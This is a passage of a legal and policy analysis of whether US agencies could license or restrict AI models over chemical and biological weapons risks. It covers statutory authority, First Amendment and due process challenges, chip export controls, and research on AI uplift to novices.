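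Critics disagree more about how the government should review models than about whether it should. De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable, but she wants published thresholds, fixed deadlines and some accountability for the results. She points out that the government has long published technical limits in export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* recommends immediate executive reforms and legislation to make them last. For CBRN risks, the government could list the kinds of help that would lead it to restrict a model, such as substantial uplift to a novice, without publishing the test questions. Developers could then run their own tests before deciding whether to approach CAISI or the NNSA.

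## What limits would courts apply?

No court has decided whether an agency can use an existing weapons law to require licenses for AI models. A developer could argue that such a requirement exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates freedom of speech, or was adopted without following the required procedure. One hypothetical rule shows how each challenge would go.

Suppose the Commerce Department issues a rule under ECRA covering any model that could materially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer must get a license before publishing the weights or giving any user, foreign or American, access to the model. Commerce cites a clause of ECRA on the activities of Americans "relating to specific" chemical or biological weapons. It relies on ECRA because the criminal statutes on these weapons do not let any agency issue licenses, and the select agent law covers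 only physical material.

### Statutory authority

For forty years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Mark and Scher explain that an agency's view can still persuade a court, depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned, and how consistent its view has been.

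Under that approach, the hypothetical rule looks weak. The word "specific" suggests an identifiable weapon or weapons program, and a general-purpose assistant has no particular connection to one. Most of ECRA concerns exports, but a developer that sells access to a customer in Ohio is not exporting. Commerce also could not claim that the rule is consistent with its past practice, because it has not used ECRA to license products for sale to Americans.

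The major questions doctrine would make Commerce's position harder to defend, because it requires Congress to grant such far-reaching powers in clear words. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to shift electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar under its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the agency power to restructure the energy market.

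Mark and Scher have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to a licensing system for AI models. They note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 and that no agency has specific authority over what models can do. Their paper is in some respects a student-level overview. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published it, calls it a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise. But the comparison with *West Virginia* is a good one, because Commerce would be using a clause about weapons to decide which general-purpose products a whole industry may sell in the United States.

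The government can reply that Commerce would be acting within its usual field, whereas the Court has often applied the doctrine to agencies that strayed from theirs. It can also point out that Congress named chemical and biological weapons in ECRA and told Commerce to keep up with emerging technologies.

The other reply is that courts should read statutes on national security and foreign affairs more generously. Justice Kavanaugh argued this in his dissent from the February 2026 tariff ruling. He wrote that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, where it has long accepted that Congress need not give the President narrow standards. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) calls his argument the better one. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed. The Supreme Court's summary of his opinion says the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and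 can apply to tariffs even though they affect foreign affairs. But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him on the doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), so his view lacked a majority. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, calls the doctrine's future far from settled.

Even if the government won that argument, it would need a statute that covers the case. The other three justices in the tariff majority reached their decision without relying on the doctrine, and they could do the same here because of the word "specific".

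The foreign affairs argument also supports export controls much better than it supports limits on domestic sales. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a law review note from June 2026, distinguishes older security measures, which mostly used American economic strength to influence foreigners, from recent ones that restructure the domestic economy. A license requirement for domestic release is closer to the recent measures. Another article, *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine*, warns that a broad version of the doctrine would threaten economic measures against nuclear proliferation and terrorism, because the statutes that authorize them are worded so broadly. That is a reason to protect sanctions and export controls, but not necessarily to protect a rule on domestic sales.

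A court that interpreted ECRA independently would therefore probably strike down the domestic half of the rule. But it might well uphold a license requirement for foreign users if Commerce could show that access to a model is an export or that selling access supports weapons work.

### Licensing as a restraint on speech

Courts presume that a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens, violates the First Amendment. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat those words as the test for stopping publication on national security grounds, although only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion.

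A license requirement is less severe than a ban, because officials may grant the license. But when a government licenses speech, courts normally require clear standards, a prompt decision and a way to challenge a refusal in court, and the government must justify the refusal. The Supreme Court developed these safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The hypothetical rule would have trouble meeting them. "Could materially help" is not a clear standard, and ECRA limits judicial review. Those limits protect Commerce from many other claims, but they would weaken its defense against this one.

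These safeguards matter only if the rule restricts speech. The closest precedents are two cases from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, reports that the State Department refused to let him share the source code or his paper describing the algorithm. A district court held that both were speech and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999, a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed about the source code. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no adequate route to a court. The panel's opinion binds no court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the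 case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs online for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

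Judges have since tended to uphold rules aimed at what software does. Mark and Scher cite the case of an engineer accused of unlawfully exporting nuclear simulation software. He argued that code is speech, but the court let the prosecution continue.

### Source code, weights, outputs and papers

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment likely protects the source code developers use to train and run models, because people write, read and discuss this code, as they did with Snuffle. The main objection is that a company that keeps its code secret isn't communicating with the public, whereas Bernstein wanted to teach and publish his. Mark and Scher acknowledge that commercial code raises different concerns. Whether the code is protected makes little difference to the hypothetical rule, because the rule would let a developer publish its code without the weights.

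Mark and Scher reach the opposite conclusion on weights. Engineers do not discuss a model's parameters one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine instead of expressing an idea to a person. They therefore compare weights to object code, which the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion did not protect. A Lawfare article argues instead that large language models have a clear claim to be treated as "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they contain.

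The best objection to Mark and Scher's view is that nobody can read a digital film file either, yet the First Amendment surely protects the film, so needing a machine to make sense of a file cannot settle the matter. But a film file always plays the film its director made, while weights can produce countless answers that nobody composed. A court would probably give weights some protection, particularly when a researcher publishes them for others to study, and then follow *Junger* by giving great importance to what the model can do. EFF, a digital rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, adds that people need access to language models for their own expression. That argument concerns users' rights and applies to closed models too.

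Mark and Scher think courts would likely protect a model's text outputs as an extension of the user's speech, without treating the model itself as a speaker. They also rely on listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail, regardless of its foreign authors' rights. Bartholdi (2026) goes further in *AI + 1A*, arguing that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's guardrails, much as social media companies do when they decide which posts to display.

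The main objection is that perhaps nobody is speaking, because a user who asks how to do something is not expressing the answer, and the developer does not know what the answer will be. Mark and Scher cite the law professor Peter Salib, who argues for this reason that AI outputs are not protected speech. They also concede that a falling tree does not speak just because someone hears it. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. The argument from listeners' rights is still persuasive, because a public that could receive only government-approved answers would lose something the First Amendment protects.

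Research papers have the strongest protection. Mark and Scher describe government classification of private AI research as a classic prior restraint. They conclude that the government would need hard evidence of imminent damage, which it may not have. The judge in the *Progressive* case did stop an article about the hydrogen bomb based on an estimate of what it might help a foreign country do, but that ruling was preliminary and concerned a weapon whose effects were well known. The hypothetical rule could avoid this problem by exempting papers, including those that describe a model's dangerous abilities in general terms.

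### How strictly a court would examine the rule

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a restriction that depends on what speech communicates. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest and has restricted no more speech than necessary to serve that interest. If the restriction has nothing to do with the message, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the restriction and that interest.

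Mark and Scher suggest that a licensing system could qualify for the easier test if it measured behavior such as a model's tendency to seek power, but they accept that preventing biological misuse will likely require content-based filters. The hypothetical rule applies to a model because of what a weapon maker could learn from its answers, so courts would more likely apply strict scrutiny.

Preventing a chemical or biological attack is a compelling interest. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that the government need not prove an attack is imminent. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups expert advice, even advice on resolving conflicts peacefully. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support restrictions on open models, since the weights would give dangerous groups resources they lack.

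*Holder* supports less than that, because the law in that case covered help that people knowingly gave to named groups, in coordination with them. The Court expressly declined to suggest that the government could ban independent speech that happened to benefit such groups. A developer that publishes weights for everyone is much closer to an independent speaker. *Holder* would much better support a rule against serving particular customers the government had identified.

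The rule would also restrict more speech than necessary in many cases. A model that could help make a weapon can also answer millions of harmless questions, and the license requirement would block those answers too. A closed-model developer would argue that filtering out dangerous answers is enough. The government would have a stronger reply for open-weight models, because a developer cannot keep its filters in place after release.

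The government would probably cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) as well. The Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale or closure of TikTok affected speech, but upheld it because of the risk that China could collect data on about 170 million American users. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because that concern did not depend on what anyone posted. But Congress had passed that law specifically about TikTok, whereas Commerce would be extending an older law to a product Congress did not mention.

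### What ECRA shields from judicial review

The earlier estimate of Commerce's chances on statutory authority assumed that a judge would read ECRA independently under *Loper Bright*. That decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. ECRA exempts Commerce from most of the APA, including its requirement to publish proposed rules for public comment, its rules for formal hearings, and its provisions on judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The exemption does not cover certain penalty proceedings or rules on foreign boycotts.

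A developer could therefore get a formal hearing if Commerce tried to impose a civil penalty, but it would have to risk breaking the rule first. Section 4821 also requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR. The hypothetical rule would trigger that duty, but a private letter would not because it does not change the regulations.

Without the APA, a company can still claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. The leading decision on such claims under ECRA is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put Changji, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. Changji denied the allegation and argued that the provision creating the list mentioned weapons, terrorism and similar threats, but not human rights.

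The court rejected the claim, which it compared to a "Hail Mary pass." To win such a claim, a company must show that the agency violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. The court gave Commerce extra deference because the case involved foreign policy. It also relied on a clause that lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out ECRA, as long as no law prohibits it.

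Several arguments against the June 2026 order would do badly under this test:

- *Access to a model is not a "release" under the EAR.* This argument concerns Commerce's own regulations, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that a company can bring an *ultra vires* claim for breaking those.
- *The Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if Commerce already had the power.* Changji made the same kind of argument from a pending bill, and the court gave it no weight.
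- *The evidence was weak.* The court refused to review the factual findings behind the listing.

The decision predates *Loper Bright*, so a company could argue that its extra deference no longer makes sense. But the demanding test for *ultra vires* claims comes from a different line of cases, which the Supreme Court endorsed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The domestic half of the hypothetical rule would still be vulnerable if a judge decided that ECRA plainly does not reach sales between Americans. The foreign half would probably survive an *ultra vires* claim, even if the judge thought Commerce had misread the statute.

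The federal government's adviser on agency procedure, ACUS, recommended in 1991 that Congress repeal the same exemption in ECRA's predecessor. ACUS saw no foreign policy or security need for it. Congress kept the exemption when it passed ECRA in 2018.

HHS would have much less protection if it issued a similar rule under the select agent law. The APA would apply, and public comment and White House review would take many months, according to Mark and Scher. HHS could argue that its rule concerns foreign affairs, which the APA exempts from public comment. The Secretary of State made a sweeping claim of this kind in March 2025, covering trade and other matters. Lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said that judges would decide for themselves what counts as foreign affairs. Donohue's *The National Security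 Administrative State* (2026) points out that the number of agencies working on national security has grown enormously since Congress passed the APA. A generous reading of the exemption would therefore cover far more of the government today than it would have in 1946, when the law passed.

### Due process and secret evidence

ECRA's exemption does not bar constitutional claims, because courts require very clear words before they conclude that Congress meant to bar them. The speech claims would therefore survive, as would a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take liberty or property without due process of law. Changji made a due process claim, but the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide it.

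Due process normally requires notice, a chance to respond and an impartial decision-maker. To decide how much procedure is required, courts weigh the importance of what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the burden that more procedure would place on the government. A company must first show that it has a real entitlement at stake. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has one in a model it has not yet built. The entitlement is much clearer for a model already on sale, with paying customers and contracts. The government would reply that the Supreme Court has recognized no vested right to trade with foreign nations, which again makes the foreign half of the rule easier to defend than the domestic half.

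The most useful precedent on secret orders is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that, before losing its property, the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence. The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence.

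On that reasoning, a developer that receives a letter like the one in June could demand the unclassified basis for it and a chance to answer. Commerce could argue that the danger was too urgent to wait. Courts have let officials seize spoiled food before a hearing, and stopping a model that was helping someone make a pathogen would be at least as urgent. Commerce would still have to hear the company promptly afterwards. Urgency would be a weak justification for the hypothetical rule, because it applies to models that nobody has released yet.

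Classified evidence makes both due process and speech claims harder to argue. Visual Compliance's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) quotes a BIS rule for giving such evidence to a court *ex parte* and *in camera*, which means the judge reads it in private and the company never sees it. The state secrets privilege goes further and removes the evidence from the case. If the government cannot defend itself without that evidence, the judge may dismiss the suit.

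This problem is especially awkward in weapons cases, because the best evidence against a model may be the dangerous answer it gave. The company could offer its own expert, but the expert might need a security clearance to learn what the government's testers had found. Secrecy can also hurt the government, because it has to justify a restriction on speech and cannot do that with evidence it refuses to show even the judge. In the TikTok case, the government filed classified evidence, but the Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record.

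### Who could sue, and when

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a court can remedy. A developer that has to withdraw a model clearly qualifies. A developer challenging the hypothetical rule before it takes effect would need to show that the rule probably covers its model. That could be uncomfortable, because the developer would have to say that its product might help someone make a weapon.

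A customer can also have standing. Legion LegalTech's complaint about the June order, as MLex summarized it, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Losing that access is a concrete injury. The government could reply that Anthropic chose to switch off the model for Americans, but the shutdown was a predictable result of the order.

Ordinary users would find it harder to bring a First Amendment claim. They could rely on their right to receive information, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court required listeners to show a specific connection to the speaker whose speech the government had suppressed. Foreign users abroad would have even less chance, since the Court has held that foreign citizens outside US territory have no First Amendment rights. If a developer gave in to informal pressure without an order, customers would also have to prove that the government caused its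 decision.

A case may end before a court reaches the main issue. The government often drops or changes an export rule during a lawsuit and then argues that the dispute is moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Western District of Texas, 2023), officials argued that a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns was moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files' export. In another challenge to export licensing, the Second Circuit (2020) decided that the plaintiff's planned activity did not need a license and dismissed his constitutional claims as moot. A court could likewise decide that the hypothetical rule did not cover a borderline model, which would let its developer go ahead but leave the rule in place for everyone else.

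The government cannot always end a lawsuit by lifting the restriction being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials removed a man from the No Fly List during his lawsuit, and the Supreme Court let the case continue because they had not shown that they would not put him back. If Legion had continued its suit after June 30, it could have cited that decision to argue that Commerce might restrict Fable 5 again.

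### Comparing the rule with three narrower measures

The government could try to reduce the same risk by demanding information, controlling one category of output, or controlling one named model. The table ranks these measures and the hypothetical rule from most to least likely to survive a lawsuit.

| Place | Measure | Statutory authority | Speech | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demand for a developer's weapons-related test results | Strong under section 705 of the DPA, while it remains in force | Stops no speech | Takes no product off the market |
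| 2 | Export license for answers containing unpublished methods for producing listed pathogens | Strong, because the control list already covers such technology | Depends on content, but narrow | A published rule gives notice to everyone |
| 3 | Order restricting foreign access to one named model | Uncertain, but ECRA makes it hard to challenge | Blocks many harmless answers | Weak if the reasons and evidence are secret |
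| 4 | License for any model that could materially help make a weapon | Weak for domestic release | Broad prior restraint with a vague standard | Affects products before anyone has identified a danger |

**Information demand.** Congress expressly authorized the government to collect information, so the government would not need to read a weapons statute broadly. A developer could object that writing reports is compelled speech, but a confidential request for existing test results is a modest burden. The demand would be more vulnerable if it required the company to run new tests or publish its views about the risk. Its most immediate legal weakness is that section 705 may soon expire.

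**Control on one category of output.** Courts already accept export controls on technical information. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld an engineer's conviction for trying to send technical data about Navy technology to China, and rejected his First Amendment challenge. The rules in that case excluded information in the public domain, as the EAR exclude published information. The output control also leaves the rest of the model available. It would be much harder to defend in court if Commerce extended it to answers given to Americans, or described the category so broadly that developers had to block answers about ordinary biology.

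**Control on one named model.** An order about one model can rest on evidence from testing that model, which is an advantage over a general rule. But the order still blocks a lot of lawful speech, and the company can complain that Commerce singled it out. Mark and Scher think an equal protection claim on those grounds would almost certainly fail, because the government needs only a rational reason for treating one company differently. A due process claim is stronger, particularly if competitors' models give the same answers and Commerce never explained its decision. In practice, the order may stay in force longer than its legal merits justify, because an is-informed letter takes effect immediately and courts will not closely examine Commerce's reading of ECRA.

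**The general license.** This hypothetical rule would rely on the broadest claim of power and affect the most speech. A court would probably strike down its domestic half for lack of statutory authority, without having to decide whether weights or outputs are speech. Commerce could improve the rule's chances considerably by limiting it to foreign users and specifying which kinds of help require a license, but the rule would then be close to the output control ranked second.

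## Should general-purpose computing be treated as dual-use?

Whether the government should control general-purpose computing because of weapons risks is a separate question from whether a court would allow it. The term "dual-use" has several meanings in US law and policy, and something that is dual-use in one sense may not be in another. Calling chips and models dual-use therefore doesn't settle whether to control them, though supporters of control often begin as if it did.

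### What "dual-use" means

In export law, ECRA's definition in the U.S. Code makes an item dual-use if it has civilian applications and also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". Nearly every computer meets that test, but the label has little legal effect by itself. BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* explains that the EAR are not limited to dual-use items. In defense procurement law, a product is dual-use if it can meet both military and nonmilitary requirements, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 4801*, so the term does not imply danger there.

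Life-sciences policy restricts research based on what it could produce. Because so much of biology could help someone do harm, federal policies labeled only a small part of it "dual use research of concern". The July 2026 policy on high-risk research replaced the last of these policies, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that the new policy relies less on lists of pathogens. It can cover research on any agent if the research aims for, achieves or substantially risks certain results and the consequences for society could be serious.

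Executive Order 14110 of 2023 applied the term to AI models. A "dual-use foundation model" had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training material.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters (individual weights).
- People could use it in a wide range of contexts.
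- It performed very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The revoked order's definition is still the clearest official attempt to specify when a general-purpose model becomes a security concern. The first task of concern it listed was giving non-experts substantial help with CBRN weapons. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards.

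The table applies the three main senses to four examples.

| Example | Export law | Life-sciences policy | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | Dual-use by definition, but most countries can receive it without a license | Not covered, though research done on it may be | Not a model |
| Cluster of advanced AI chips | Dual-use and on the control list | Not covered, though research done on it may be | Not a model, but the largest clusters had a separate reporting duty |
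| General chatbot | Dual-use by definition, but its weights have no list entry | Covered only if a researcher uses it in covered work | Covered if it is large and capable enough |
| Pathogen-design model | Dual-use by definition, but its weights have no list entry | Building it may count as life-sciences research, but purely computational work is mostly allowed | Probably not covered, because its uses are narrow |

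The pathogen-design model has the closest connection to a weapon, but none of the three systems clearly restricts it. The July 2026 policy comes nearest to doing so because its definition of life-sciences research, quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*, includes bioinformatics. The chip cluster faces the strictest controls, although it contains no biological information.

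### How the government controls computing now

BIS classifies AI chips mainly by speed. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), calculated at whichever bit length gives the highest result:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A laptop chip that performs 50 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 400. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, performs about 1,980 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

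Under the October 2023 rules, the top tier of entry 3A090 on the control list starts at a TPP of 4,800. It also includes chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter is high enough. BIS adopted this density test to replace a limit on the speed of connections between chips, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia had already designed a chip for the Chinese market that stayed just under the connection limit. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain the controlled chips, and paragraphs marked ".z" cover products listed elsewhere that contain them.

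Section 744.23 of the EAR adds controls based on use. It requires a license for certain items if the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The definition depends on speed and physical size, with a minimum of 100 quadrillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers. The section also restricts advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in one of those countries or Macau, even if the chips are going elsewhere.

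BIS changed these controls twice in 2026, in opposite directions. In January it relaxed its policy on exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to customers in China and Macau. BIS had presumed it would refuse these licenses, but under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026) it reviews applications case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The exporter must also certify that American customers will not face delays and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. BIS still presumes refusal for a Chinese company's operations in third countries, so the company may find it easier to get the chips for use in China than in a third country.

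In November, BIS tightened the rules on renting computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented time on them in other countries, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. New section 744.24 requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or a parent in the restricted countries. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips at full power, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

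A customer cannot avoid the limit by dividing its work between linked data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". If a data center will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use.

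The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. BIS says section 744.23 already covered some rentals, which could make past deals unlawful, but Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about past deals contestable. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule, because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new statute.

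These chip rules depend on speed, quantity and nationality, not on whether anyone will use the computing for a CBRN weapon. The main exception based on what the chips do is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. When BIS introduced the controls in October 2022, it did mention weapons of mass destruction among the military systems China could develop with advanced chips.

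### The case for stricter control

Supporters of stricter control want the government to restrict powerful chips or models before anyone misuses them. To justify this on CBRN grounds, they need to establish four premises:

1. AI models give people real uplift toward CBRN weapons.
2. Developers cannot remove the dangerous help without also removing general ability.
3. The government can control something that dangerous models need, such as chips or weights.
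4. The controls cost less than the harm they prevent.

Someone can accept that AI creates a serious biological risk and still oppose chip controls, because the risk establishes only the first premise.

### Evidence on uplift

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a preregistered randomized trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modeled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use large language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

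About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. But so few people in either group finished that it is weak evidence about rare successes, which matter because an attacker needs to succeed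 only once.

Tests on paper or on a computer have found larger effects than the laboratory trial did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. An earlier test of this kind, a RAND study that Hyperdimensional cited in early 2024, found that AI made no statistically significant difference to the quality of plans for a hypothetical biological attack. The gap between the larger effects and the laboratory result suggests that current tests of knowledge overstate what a beginner can do with real equipment.

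Developers have relied mostly on tests of knowledge and planning. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain CBRN weapons. In one small trial, experts scored plans written with Opus 4 at 63 percent on average, and plans written with only the internet at 25 percent. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted as a precaution, so their decisions do not show that the models gave that much help.

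In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This claim is stronger than the one from 2025, but it concerns a different group of people. A state laboratory with trained staff may gain a lot from a model that would not get a beginner past the first failed experiment.

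Outside checks on these determinations are rare. The nonprofit SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2026).

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. The models in the earlier trial were about a year old when Anthropic released Mythos 5, so its result cannot show that current models are safe. Developers' claims about newer models cannot replace such a trial, because they rest largely on tests that outsiders cannot repeat. The evidence supports a fairly strong case for testing and safeguards on leading models, but it does not yet show that access to a chatbot removes the practical difficulty of making a weapon.

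### Separating dangerous help from general ability

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that no particular mode or narrow capability separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and someone who has the weights can easily train away its refusals. If they are right, controlling the whole model may be the only reliable way to control its dangerous capabilities.

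But a developer can leave some of the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material relevant to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted efforts to add the missing knowledge through further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. For open-weight models, this works much better than adding refusals at the end of training.

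The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so filtering will not stop someone who already has the right documents. Filtering also might not work on much larger models, which may be able to work out missing facts from general science. Developers of closed models can also use classifiers to block requests, and can suspend suspicious users. The second premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it could become true for models that can work out answers they were not trained on.

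### Chips and weights as chokepoints

TIME's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) argues for controlling AI chips. Developers train the most advanced models in large data centers on tens of thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to make and come from a tightly controlled supply chain. The article proposes that governments control every stage, from chipmaking equipment to the trained model.

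Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, accept that the chip supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch manufacturer. But they expect the concentration to be temporary and cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China despite tight controls. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have.

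These are serious objections to relying on chip controls for decades, though a control that delays a rival by several years could still be worthwhile. The bigger problem for CBRN policy is that chip controls target countries, while much of the concern about uplift involves individuals. A would-be attacker in Ohio can subscribe to a frontier model or download an open one, and running either takes far less computing than training it. Restricting sales to Malaysia would hinder him only if it delayed a foreign developer's release of a dangerous open model.

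Individual access is better controlled through the weights, because everyone who uses a closed model must go through the company that holds its weights. This control works only while the weights stay secret and no comparable open model exists. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models one generation behind the leaders were free to download. Controlling the weights of leading models can therefore give the government and suppliers of synthetic DNA time to prepare, but it probably cannot keep a capability scarce permanently.

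### The nuclear analogy

Supporters of chip controls often compare chips with weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The TIME article notes that 32 countries operate nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons, and it attributes the difference to international control over the materials. On this view, governments could similarly share the benefits of AI while restricting the means of building its most dangerous forms.

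The comparison depends on three features of nuclear weapons.

Nobody can make a nuclear explosive without special nuclear material, which few countries can produce. Chips are less scarce, because factories make them in large numbers and someone who lacks the best ones can use a larger number of older ones. A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

**Verification.** Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium and check whether any is missing. They could also count chips, but a data center training a weather model may look much like one training a model to design toxins, and inspectors would need access to the software to tell them apart. Moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across a border is relatively easy to notice, as Klyman and Piliero point out, but sending model weights is harder to detect.

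Nuclear explosives have essentially one use, and Horowitz and Kahn add that even one old bomb transforms a country's position. They describe AI as an enabling technology that has mostly commercial uses and gains value gradually as its performance improves. They compare its contribution to weapons programs with that of more physics graduates, whom the government does not regulate like weapons. This comparison somewhat understates existing controls, since Part 810 restricts some training of foreigners in nuclear work. But a general chatbot has far more uses than a course on reactor design.

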